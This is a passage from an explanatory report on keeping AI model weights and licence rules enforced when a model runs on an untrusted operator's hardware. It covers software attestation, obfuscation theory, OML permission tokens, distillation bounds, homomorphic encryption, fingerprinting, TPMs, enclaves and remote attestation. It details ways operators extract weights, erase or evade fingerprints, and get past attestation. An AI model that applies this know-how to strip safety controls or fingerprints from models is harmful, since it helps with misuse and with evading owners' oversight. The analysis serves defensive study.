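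Seshadri and colleagues calculate how many rounds this takes. Suppose cheating costs *o* extra processor cycles per round, the processor runs at *c* cycles per second, and the attacker can save at most *a* seconds elsewhere, for example by having a faster network connection. The number of rounds *n* then has to satisfy:

*n* > *c* × *a* / *o*

In their test, *c* was 2.8 billion, *a* was about a quarter of a millisecond and *o* was 0.6. This gives a minimum of about 1.2 million rounds, and they used 2.5 million to be safe. The whole calculation took roughly 49 milliseconds, and cheating added about half a millisecond.

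The researchers tested Pioneer for two hours at each of two places on a local network. It caught the altered code every time. At one of the places it also rejected unaltered code in 5 out of 60 tests, which they attributed to variation in network delays and expected to avoid with better estimates of those delays.

Because its margin is only half a millisecond, Pioneer needs strict assumptions. The remote computer must know the PC's exact processor, clock speed and memory delay. The PC must have only one processor and be unable to get help from a faster machine. The operator must not modify the hardware. Seshadri and colleagues also could not prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and a faster version would give an attacker time to cheat. They said their implementation did not defend against the attack Wurster and colleagues had described, but suggested ways to do so.

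*Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, lists similar assumptions for software-based schemes in general. It adds that the device must be within one network hop of the computer that checks it.

A dishonest hospital could violate most of these conditions. It could speed up its processor or pass the calculation to a faster computer. The model's owner is probably connecting over the internet, where delays can easily vary by more than half a millisecond. Pioneer also needs the program it starts to be self-contained, whereas an executor for a large model depends on GPU drivers and other software. Seshadri and colleagues had a different use in mind, in which a company's administrator checks the company's own computers for malicious software, so the person in charge of the hardware wants the check to work.

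Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) found problems even on simpler devices, attacking several software-based schemes on commercially available sensors. Some of these schemes assume that the device has no free memory in which to hide malicious code, but one attack makes room by compressing the code already there. Another builds its harmful behaviour from fragments of the device's legitimate code. The researchers also argued that the weaknesses would be difficult to fix.

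Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) complained that designers had discussed their assumptions only vaguely, which made the security claims hard to trust. They worked out conditions under which software attestation would be provably secure, including a strict time limit and incompressible memory contents. But as *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) points out, they did not turn this analysis into a working scheme on real hardware.

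Researchers have kept trying because hardware protection also has drawbacks. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* mentions the cost, the work of adapting software, and the need to trust whoever installs the secrets in the chip. Hardware flaws are also very hard to fix after the hardware has been sold. Seshadri and colleagues had a recent example in 2005. Cryptographers had just found a serious weakness in SHA-1, the hash function used by the security chips of the time, and the only way to replace it was to replace the chips.

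### Models taken from phones

Mobile apps show how well software locks protect models in practice. When a developer builds a model into an app, every user gets a copy of the weights and becomes an operator. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues studied how well developers protected these models. Part of the study analysed 82 apps while they were running. The researchers concluded that an unsophisticated attack could still steal the models from most of the apps that protected them.

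Encryption failed because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Some apps did not erase the decrypted copy afterwards, which gave an attacker plenty of time to take it. Sun and colleagues partly blamed the phones, which offered few practical ways to protect data in memory.

One successful attack could affect many apps, because developers often used the same models. Sun and colleagues extracted encrypted models from 18 apps and found that 347 apps used the same models with the same protection. They also found poorly protected licences in software kits from several suppliers, including the Chinese AI company SenseTime. This is a weakness in usage control, because someone who copies a licence may be able to use the software without paying.

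*Symbolic verification for device and application integrity remote attestation protocols on Android* reports that people can usually get around software-based integrity checks by repackaging the app or by rooting the phone, which gives them administrator rights. A hospital's administrators already have such rights on their own servers, while phone users usually have to do some work to get them.

### What a software lock is worth

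A software lock can still prevent casual copying. If an employee copies a sealed container onto a laptop, the weights stay encrypted and the executor will not run. To break the lock, the employee needs skill, time and a clear intention to break the rules. The leak of Mistral's model might have been less likely if the customer's staff had received only a locked copy.

A lock can also be useful if it only delays an attacker. Chang and Atallah point out that many software companies need protection only long enough to sell a new product, and will accept that somebody breaks it later. This partly applies to AI models, which lose commercial value as better ones appear. It does not apply to safety rules, because a model that can help someone cause serious harm may still be able to do so years after its owner has stopped selling it.

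Models also lack one of the main advantages software locks give other programs. Aucsmith, like Chang and Atallah, wants each customer's copy to be protected differently, so that breaking one doesn't break the rest. An owner can vary the executor in this way, but the weights inside are normally the same for everyone. An attacker who extracts them from the least careful customer's machine can share them with anybody, without the lock. The owner therefore has to consider what the weights would be worth to everyone who might receive them, not just to one hospital.

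Cheng and colleagues accept that perfect protection is impossible, and the system they built relies on deterrence. The owner trains the model to give secret replies to secret questions, which they call fingerprints. A company that hosts the model pays a deposit and agrees to report every use. Independent testers send the secret questions to publicly available services. If a service gives the secret reply but has no record of permission for that query, the company loses its deposit.

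If a company fails to get permission for a fraction *α* of its queries, the chance of catching it with *n* independent questions is 1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a company that cheats on 10% of queries, 50 questions give a 99.5% chance of detection. In experiments, a model with about 7 billion parameters could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, about half or more survived fine-tuning on other data.

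This works only if the testers can send questions to the model. They could catch a company that sells access to an unlicensed copy over the internet, but not a hospital that runs one on its internal network for its own doctors.

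## What can mathematics guarantee about a locked model?

Software locks make an attack laborious, but nobody can prove how laborious. For many encryption schemes, by contrast, cryptographers have proved that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved despite decades of effort. The owner of a locked model would like a similar proof that the hospital's administrators could not get past the licence check, however long they studied the code.

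### A program that reveals only its answers

An obfuscator turns a program *P* into a disguised program *O*(*P*). *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, studies the strictest version, in which *O*(*P*) is a "virtual black box". This means that people could learn anything they can efficiently work out from the code of *O*(*P*) just by sending queries to *P*. A hospital that held a model in this form would learn no more from it than from an online service, and couldn't remove the licence check, just as it can't remove a check on somebody else's server.

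Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The core of the proof uses two long random strings, *a* and *b*, and two small programs:

- *C* returns *b* if its input is *a*, and returns 0 for any other input.
- *D* takes another program as its input and runs that program on *a*. It returns 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone can only send queries to *C* and *D*. If the strings are 128 bits long, each guess at *a* has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of being right, so in practice *C* always returns 0. *D* does too, because the person would need to know *b* to write a program that returns it. This person can't tell *C* from an imitation that returns 0 for every input.

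Someone who has the code can tell the real *C* from the imitation at once by giving it to *D* as input. *D* returns 1 for the real *C* and 0 for the imitation. Scrambling *C* makes no difference, because a scrambled *C* still turns *a* into *b*. So however good the obfuscator is, someone with the code can learn a fact that they couldn't learn from the answers alone. To finish the proof, Barak and colleagues join *C* and *D* into a single program. They also adapt the proof to circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length. An obfuscated *C* might be too long to feed into *D*, so *D* has to process it one gate at a time.

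The result still holds if the obfuscated program only approximately matches the original, and even for very shallow circuits made of threshold gates, which resemble the simplest artificial neurons. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose key can be extracted from any program that encrypts with it. White-box cryptography, the practice of hiding a key in a program, therefore can't work for every cipher.

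A scan-reading model does not resemble *C* and *D*. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) objects that Barak and colleagues designed functions that reveal their own internal state, which practical programs are unlikely to do. The objection is fair, and the theorem doesn't rule out a virtual black box for some particular neural network. But the owner can't rely on a general method and would need a separate proof for that kind of model.

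### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, has to make two programs look alike if they are the same size and give the same answer to every input. More exactly, for any two such circuits *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub>, and any efficient test *T* that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[*T*(iO(*C*<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[*T*(iO(*C*<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

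"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer.

Indistinguishability obfuscation would be easy with unlimited computing time. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) gives the standard method, which lists all circuits of the same size as the original in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of the same size then give the same output, so nobody can tell which one the obfuscator started from. It is difficult to get a similar effect quickly.

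Researchers proposed many fast constructions, but each relied on an assumption invented for the purpose, and others broke several of these assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, were the first to rely only on problems with a long history of study. Their construction covers all circuits of practical (polynomial) size if four problems are hard enough:

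- In certain algebraic groups, recognising whether three hidden exponents are related by multiplication.
- Solving linear equations when every equation contains a small error.
- Solving linear equations when a few equations contain arbitrary errors and the rest are exact.
- Telling truly random bits from the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

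These problems must be hard even for attackers with more than polynomial time, a stronger requirement than usual. A large quantum computer could solve the first of them. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several constructions meant to withstand quantum attack, but one of the newest again depends on a newly invented problem.

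iO makes programs too large for it to be practical on real models. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews one family of constructions in which a program of size *s* grew to order *s*<sup>10.92</sup>, which later work reduced to *s*<sup>5</sup>. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *s* is at least 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>, and its fifth power is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Jain and colleagues guarantee only that the growth is polynomial. Some newer methods keep the size nearly proportional to *s*, but only when a short proof exists that the two programs are equivalent. In others, the size depends only on the secret part of the program, which would help with a small secret inside a large public program. But in a locked model the weights are the secret, and they make up nearly the whole program.

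Even if iO added no computational overhead, it would not guarantee that the weights stay hidden. It makes equivalent programs look alike, but if every program that computes a function reveals some secret, the obfuscated one does too. Cryptographers have proved that an efficient iO is "best-possible", meaning that it leaks no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. This protects the weights only if some such version of the locked model hides them.

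### Why software cannot count its own runs

Obfuscation also does not prevent copying. Suppose the licence allows 1,000 scans and the executor keeps count. The hospital can save the whole package before the first scan and restore it after the thousandth, which resets the count to zero even if the counter is perfectly unreadable.

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) studies what it would take to stop this. A one-time program accepts a single input, chosen by the user, and then "self destructs" without revealing anything except the result. It cannot consist of software alone, because a program and its stored data are a string of bits that a user can copy. The user can then run each copy on a different input, and neither copy can detect that the other has been run.

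Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a piece of hardware called a one-time memory. It holds two secrets, gives the user whichever one they request, and destroys the other. The program comes with one such memory for each bit of its input, containing one key for a 0 and one for a 1. The keys for a complete input unlock the calculation for that input only. The unused keys are then gone, so even a copy of the software can't be run on a different input. They wanted the hardware to be as simple as possible so that people could examine it thoroughly for leaks.

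The same idea extends to programs that run *k* times. But a blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) points out that nobody makes the hardware the theory requires, which probably explains why one-time programs are not in use. The post describes an attempt to get the same effect from security hardware already in phones and cloud services. Large models are a further problem because each run uses up a specially encrypted version of the entire calculation. A licence for 1,000 scans would require shipping far more data than 1,000 ordinary copies of the model.

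### A permission for every question

OML, the framework by Cheng and colleagues, instead lets the hospital copy the locked model as often as it likes, but requires a new permission from the owner for every question.

To ask about a scan *x*, the hospital computes a hash of the scan, *h*(*x*), and sends it to the owner. The owner returns a permission token *p*<sub>*x*</sub> = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*), where σ is a signing method and *k* is the owner's secret key. The hospital then runs the locked model, *M*<sub>oml</sub>, on the scan and the token together. If *M* is the original model and *d* measures how far apart two answers are, the locked model has to meet three conditions:

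- **Fidelity:** with the right token, *d*(*M*<sub>oml</sub>(*x*, *p*<sub>*x*</sub>), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε<sub>utility</sub>. Paying customers get nearly the original answer.
- **Protection:** with any invalid token *p*, *d*(*M*<sub>oml</sub>(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > ε<sub>robust</sub>, where ε<sub>robust</sub> is larger than ε<sub>utility</sub>. Everyone else gets a noticeably worse answer.
- **Overhead:** the locked model takes at most 1 + ε<sub>overhead</sub> times as long as the original.

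A token works for only one scan, so sharing it doesn't help anyone analyze another. However, the user must contact the owner for every scan. An air-gapped hospital couldn't stock up on tokens, because each one depends on a scan that the doctors have not taken yet.

Privacy also conflicts with safety in this design. The owner receives *h*(*x*) and not *x*, so the scan can stay private, but the owner also can't see what a language model's user is asking. Cheng and colleagues want the tokens to enforce safety rules before the model answers, but an owner who sees only a hash can decide just who may ask and how often. To judge whether a question is dangerous, the owner would have to see it or trust some other program to check it.

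A secure scheme resists two kinds of attack. In both, the attacker has the locked model, can inspect and alter every part of it, and may obtain up to *N* genuine permissions before facing a new, randomly chosen question. In the extraction test, the attacker must already have built a separate model that answers the question nearly as well as *M* without any token. In the forgery test, the attacker must produce a token that gets a good answer from the locked model. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a given amount of time and a given *N* succeeds at either test more than a small fraction of the time.

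Under these definitions, a lucky guess counts as a success. If 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy, a model that always reports "healthy" passes the extraction test nine times out of ten. A freely available language model would also match a locked one on many easy questions. The tests need a baseline, so that an attacker succeeds only by doing better than someone who never had the locked model.

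### What the OML theorems prove

Cheng and colleagues begin by showing that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. If the number of possible questions is finite, the attacker can ask them all and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, the attacker can keep collecting random examples until a new model fits them as closely as desired.

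An owner learns little about real attackers from this, because nobody will ever complete the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The theorem is mainly useful for keeping owners from claiming too much.

A more encouraging theorem states that OML is possible if iO exists for the kind of model in question and nobody can forge the owner's signatures. The construction takes the simple wrapper, which runs *M* for a valid token and otherwise returns noise, and obfuscates the whole program. This part of the proof works: unless they guess luckily, an attacker who gets a good answer to a new question without permission must have forged a signature, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

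The argument about extraction is much looser. Cheng and colleagues compare the wrapper with an equivalent program in which the check and the model are thoroughly entangled. Under iO the two look the same after obfuscation, so a method for cutting the check out of one would also work on the other. They treat this as a contradiction because nobody should be able to separate the check from the model in the entangled program. But they assume that such a program exists, which is most of what they need to prove. Their argument supports only the conditional claim that if some version of the model resists having its check removed, an obfuscated wrapper of similar size does too.

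Cheng and colleagues treat iO as an ideal to aim for with methods that need less computation, including one based on protected hardware. They don't propose using iO itself in practice.

### Learning a copy from the answers

Their last theorem is about an attacker who never touches the lock. This attacker pays for *N* answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. Cheng and colleagues show that the attacker will succeed if

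*N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here *d* is the pseudo-dimension, not distance as before. It measures how flexible a family of models is, and therefore how many examples it takes to identify one of them. ε is the average squared error the attacker will tolerate in the copy, δ is the chance that the attempt fails, and *C* is a constant.

An attacker can therefore eventually train a copy from authorised answers alone. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the model's complexity, and halving the error takes four times as many. Extra certainty takes few additional answers, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Locking the weights does not affect this result, because the attacker uses only answers that the owner agreed to provide. The result applies equally to an enclave, an online service and a flawless virtual black box.

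For a large neural network, *d* is usually about as large as the number of weights, or larger. With 70 billion weights, an error of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives a figure of about 7 trillion answers. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would take about 19 million years to collect that many.

The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for the attacker, but it doesn't show that fewer would be too few. A cap on queries above that number won't protect the model, and a lower cap may not either. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues estimate an attacker's total cost as the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. They treat learning theory as setting a minimum for the number of answers, but this theorem can't set one.

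Attackers of real language models have several advantages that the formula doesn't include. They can start from a good open model instead of from nothing. They can choose revealing questions, whereas the theorem assumes random ones. One answer may run to hundreds of words and give the attacker far more information than a single number would. And an attacker may want only one skill, such as reading chest scans, for which a small model may be enough.

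Other assumptions in the theorem favour the attacker. It assumes that the family of models the attacker searches includes the original, so the attacker must know or guess the design. It also assumes that training finds the best fit in that family, but training a large network doesn't guarantee this and can be expensive. Even a copy with a low average error can fail on rare cases. For example, a copied model that reads scans might match the original on ordinary fractures and still miss an unusual tumour.

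Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Cheng and colleagues list it among the attacks on their own system, and say that it takes more computation than other attacks but might match the original's performance. Normal use helps such an attacker, because every scan the hospital reads with the model under its licence also becomes a training example. The owner can limit the number of answers, raise their price or forbid training in the contract, but an honest customer also has good reasons to want many answers and to keep them on file.

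### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption would protect the weights without obfuscation. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation.

In Cheng and colleagues' version, the owner encrypts the weights and gives them to the hospital with a public key. The hospital encrypts a scan with that key and runs the model entirely on encrypted numbers. It then sends the encrypted finding to the owner, who decrypts it only if the hospital has a valid permission. The hospital never has readable weights in memory, which were the weak point of the software locks. The security depends on well-studied mathematical problems.

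The calculation usually becomes between 1,000 and 100,000 times slower, according to Cheng and colleagues. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days. The slowdown grows with the number of steps in the calculation, partly because each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the computer has to keep reducing that noise before it ruins the result. The result can also be less accurate. Some schemes handle only whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights. Functions that are not made up of additions and multiplications also need approximations.

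Besides being slow, this version takes away the privacy that made the hospital want a local model, because the owner decrypts every finding and can read it. The hospital also can't get an answer without a connection to the owner. An ordinary online service would give it much the same thing without the delay.

The owner also needs protection from a dishonest hospital, which could send an encrypted weight and claim that it was an encrypted finding. By decrypting such requests, the owner would hand over the model piece by piece. The owner therefore needs proof that each value sent for decryption is really an answer from the model. Cheng and colleagues mention such proof only as an option, but it looks essential against a hostile operator.

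Functional encryption comes closer to what an owner wants. The hospital would get an encrypted version of its scan, run the locked model on it, and obtain only the unencrypted finding, without the owner having to decrypt anything. So far it works only for a very small set of functions, and Cheng and colleagues say it doesn't scale at all.

Mathematics can do more to guarantee integrity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable computing, in which a computer produces a proof that a specific output came from running a specific program on a specific input. Forging a proof is practically impossible under standard assumptions, and checking one usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. A doctor at another clinic could use such a proof to confirm that a finding came from the approved model. The proofs wouldn't help the owner enforce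 a licence, because a hospital with readable weights can run the model without producing one.

### Catching the copy afterwards

None of these methods is yet practical for protecting a large model, so Cheng and colleagues instead use the secret questions and replies they call fingerprints. A company that cheats on a fraction α of its queries goes undetected after *n* test questions with probability (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.6% for α = 5% and *n* = 100. With 1,024 questions, even a company that cheats on only 1.4% of its queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

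Each fingerprint works only once, because the company sees the question and can then block it. The 1,024 fingerprints that Cheng and colleagues planted in their test model would therefore allow fewer than three tests a day over a one-year licence.

The fingerprints also have to work in ordinary use. Companies often add standing instructions to each user's question, and with such instructions the model gave the secret reply to only 62% of the secret questions. Training it on examples with instructions raised this to 99% but lowered its score on general tests from 0.55 to 0.46. A compromise gave 94% and a score of 0.50. In a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, the same training raised the figure from 47% to 98% without lowering its test score.

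Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a standard set of about 50,000 instructions, as an honest customer might, and counted how many fingerprints still worked.

| Fingerprints planted | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Planting eight times as many, 8,192 instead of 1,024, left only about 460 more in working order.

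Customers who cooperate are harder to catch. If every copy has different fingerprints, several customers can compare their copies' answers and refuse to reply when the answers disagree. To counter this, Cheng and colleagues plant each fingerprint in many copies, in overlapping patterns that gradually reveal who took part. For *K* cooperating customers among *N* copies, the number of fingerprints grows in proportion to *K*² log *N* + *K*⁴ log *K*. They suggest planning for groups of perhaps ten. With 1,000 copies, the formula gives more than 20,000 fingerprints before including its constant factors, far more than their model could hold. The formula covers only groups that reply unanimously or by majority vote. Catching a group that can use any strategy would take a prohibitive number of fingerprints.

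A company can also attack the fingerprints on its own, with a single copy of the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on OML, tested such attacks on ten published fingerprinting methods. They assumed the company had the weights and knew how the method worked, but didn't know the secret questions. For eight of the methods, every test question failed to identify the model. The failure rate was 94% for another and 65% for the last. The models stayed useful to ordinary customers, and in one case the attack reduced the model's performance by less than 5%.

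Careless design does not fully explain the weaknesses. Many methods train the model to memorise its secret replies, which makes it unusually confident when it gives one, and a company can watch for this. Weaker memorisation would be harder to notice, but the model then tends to forget the fingerprints during ordinary fine-tuning.

A company can also try to erase the fingerprints from the weights. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports removing planted fingerprints from several kinds of language model with fewer than 1,000 training examples, while keeping the models' performance. Newer fingerprints are not reliably sturdier. *EverTracer* (2025) proposes a fingerprint and tests it against a company that deletes 5% or 10% of each question. Its fingerprint held up better on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, while an older method did the reverse, so an owner could not predict from one model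 how well a fingerprint would survive on another.

If only a share *s* of the fingerprints still works after these attacks, the chance of escaping detection becomes (1 − α*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the most resistant method that Nasery and colleagues tested, a company that cheats on 5% of its queries and faces 100 questions would escape about 17% of the time instead of 0.6%. For the eight methods that failed completely, *s* is zero, and asking more questions doesn't help.

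Fingerprinting can still expose people who don't expect a test. Nasery and colleagues cite Llama3-V, a model released in 2024 without credit to the model it came from. Members of the public compared the two models' answers, and the developers eventually withdrew Llama3-V. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their fingerprint system does not enforce safety rules. They point instead to research on training models that stay safe even when somebody fine-tunes them for misuse.

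## How do hardware enclaves and remote attestation work?

A hospital administrator can replace any program on the hospital's server, including one added to check the checker. Hardware makers therefore give the chip a signing key that the administrator can't read, and have the machine compute a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software as it loads. The chip signs the measurements so that the model's owner can verify remotely which executor the hospital has started. Newer processors also prevent the operating system from accessing the executor's memory.

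### Recording what a machine loads

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most business PCs. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace it to the malware of the late 1990s, which could disable antivirus software once it gained the same privileges. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wanted a chip that would keep a record of the computer's software outside ordinary memory and add no more than a dollar to the cost of a PC. The resulting chip responds to commands but does not inspect the computer.

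The record is in special registers. Software cannot write a value into one of these registers directly. It can only send the TPM a hash, which the TPM combines with the value already there. This is the extend rule:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

H is a hash function, and the comma means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. In a measured boot, each piece of code hashes the next piece, extends a register with the result, and only then runs it. If the register starts at 0 and the machine loads its firmware, then a bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), then the kernel (the operating system's core), the register goes through three values:

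- *R*<sub>1</sub> = H(0, H(firmware))
- *R*<sub>2</sub> = H(*R*<sub>1</sub>, H(bootloader))
- *R*<sub>3</sub> = H(*R*<sub>2</sub>, H(kernel))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last two digits. The three components have the hashes 31, 58 and 12, and an intruder's altered bootloader has the hash 59.

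| Component loaded | Register, original software | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (31) | 31 | 31 |
| Bootloader (58, or 59 if altered) | 75 | 76 |
| Kernel (12) | 37 | 44 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value is different because it depends on everything that came before. The order matters too. Loading the original kernel before the original bootloader would give 61.

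With the toy rule, the altered bootloader could hide itself by reporting a kernel hash of 5, which would bring the register back to 37. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the calculation runs in only one direction, so software can't remove a measurement once the TPM has recorded it. The altered bootloader can still lie about the kernel, but by then the firmware has recorded the bootloader's own hash.

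Nothing measures the first piece of code before it runs, so Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected. An attacker who could change it could make it send the TPM the expected hashes while loading something else.

The final value also doesn't show which component changed, so the machine keeps a log of each measurement. Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* explains how its attestation system uses this log. The verifier repeats the extend calculations from the log and checks that they produce the register values the TPM signed. It then compares the log with a description of the approved software, and fails the machine if the two don't match. The machine can keep the log on an ordinary disk, because any change to the log would produce values that don't match the signed ones.

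Early TPMs supported only one hash function, SHA-1. TPM 2.0 allows replacements for it, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a new version of the specification from March 2026.

### Refusing and reporting

Secure boot verifies each component before running it and cancels the start-up if one is not approved. Measured boot lets the machine start in any state but records that state and can report it, as Trusted Computing Platforms' *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes* explains. According to *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, measured boot only stores the hash, which someone else can verify later.

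Secure boot is very useful to an honest hospital because it stops an intruder's bootloader from running. It does much less for the model's owner, because the hospital's administrator can usually turn it off in the firmware settings or add another approved key without the owner ever finding out. Measured boot, which a machine can use alongside secure boot, lets the owner find out, provided the machine has to report before it gets something it needs, such as the key to the weights.

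Even so, a TPM wouldn't keep the weights secret. It can show that the hospital started an unmodified copy of Linux, but an administrator of unmodified Linux can read any program's memory. The owner could insist on an operating system that nobody can log in to, but the weights would still be in ordinary memory chips. The TPM doesn't encrypt that memory, so the hospital could connect a device to read the weights.

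### Isolating the executor

Trusted execution environments protect the memory itself. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates an enclave, which is part of a single program. The processor hashes the enclave's code and starting data as they load, and this hash becomes the enclave's measurement. After that, only code inside the enclave can read its contents, which the processor encrypts whenever they go to main memory. The operating system still controls when the enclave runs and can stop it at any time.

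Developers have to adapt their programs to SGX. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited use to this extra work, poor compatibility with existing software and slow performance. Chip makers have since moved towards confidential virtual machines, which isolate a whole virtual machine and can run ordinary programs without changes. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

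With TDX, the hypervisor has to use the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special mode of the processor, to create, run or delete a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts each machine's private memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never has. Each machine also has a region of shared memory, which it needs to exchange data with the disk and the network.

Encryption alone would not stop the host from swapping one encrypted page for another or putting back an old one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) therefore lists integrity as a separate property, meaning that the hardware detects corrupted, replayed or remapped memory. Integrity also addresses the attack that defeated self-checking code, in which the operating system showed the guards one copy of a program while the processor ran another. Inside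 a protected machine, the host can no longer freely control which memory the program reads, and the program no longer has to measure itself.

Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, is older and simpler. It divides the whole device into a normal world, for the main operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The manufacturer usually decides what runs in the secure world, so a model owner would need the manufacturer's cooperation to run a model there. Arm has a newer design, CCA, for confidential virtual machines.

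| Technology | What it isolates | What the owner must trust | Attackers the maker claims to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave | Other software on the machine, including the operating system and hypervisor; someone who reads the memory chips |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor, its firmware, the TDX module, Intel's signing enclave and all software in the virtual machine | The hypervisor and the host's administrators; some attackers with physical access |
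| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor, the firmware of its built-in security processor and all software in the virtual machine | The hypervisor and the host's administrators; someone who reads the memory chips, but not someone who alters memory traffic while the machine runs |
| Arm TrustZone | One secure world per device | The chip, the secure world's operating system and whoever supplies it | Software in the normal world, including the main operating system |

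Researchers have defeated some of these protections. The makers generally leave software developers to defend against at least some side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes or which memory it uses. Schambach and colleagues also exclude side channels from the attacks their system must resist, although they assume an attacker who controls the host and can probe its memory.

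A confidential virtual machine is easier to use than an enclave, but the owner has to trust far more software. Schambach and colleagues found a serious example of the risk in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can use a single standard command to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and take full control of it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the command line runs inside the virtual machine.

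Their solution adds a component to the virtual machine's kernel that measures the AI application separately. The application receives its secrets only after this second check, and the modified kernel stops anyone from dumping a program's memory. For the scan-reading model, the owner would also need to build the virtual machine without any login for the hospital's staff. If the approved software includes a login, the hospital can pass attestation without tampering with anything and then read the weights.

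### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. It describes three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the verdict. In one example, a manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model from its customers.

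In the hospital's case, the attester is the confidential virtual machine that contains the executor. The relying party is the owner's server, and the verifier could be a separate service or part of the same server. With TDX, an attestation goes roughly like this:

1. The executor contacts the owner's server, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The executor creates a new pair of keys. It asks the TDX module for a report on the virtual machine, and has the module include the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
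3. Intel's quoting enclave, a small program on the same computer but outside the virtual machine, signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
4. The executor sends the quote to the owner's server, which passes it to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature. It follows the certificates from the attestation key to a key that Intel certified for that processor, and from there to Intel's root certificate. It also checks whether Intel has revoked any of them.
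6. The verifier confirms that the quote contains the right nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software that the owner has approved.
7. The verifier signs its verdict, and the owner's server accepts or refuses the machine under its own rules.

The messages pass through the hospital's computer and network, so its administrators can block them but can't usefully change them, because any change would invalidate a signature.

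The nonce prevents the hospital from saving a good quote, altering the software and sending the old quote later. Without the new public key, the hospital could let a genuine virtual machine produce the quote and then take over the connection with another program. The owner's server can encrypt its reply with that key, so only the virtual machine that produced the quote can read it.

Birkholz and colleagues compare the arrangement above to an employer's background check, because the relying party passes the evidence to someone else to judge. In the "passport" arrangement they also describe, the attester first gets a signed verdict from the verifier, then shows it to one or more relying parties. A hospital that uses models from several owners might prefer this, because one verdict could be enough for all of them. Each owner would have to trust the same verifier and decide how old a verdict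 it would accept.

A signed timestamp avoids the live exchange that a nonce requires, but it needs a clock that the verifier can trust. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have access only to a clock outside their protection. An enclave therefore doesn't stop the hospital from setting back the date to extend its licence. The owner's server can use its own clock to refuse a new attestation after the licence ends, but an executor that is already running needs another source for the date.

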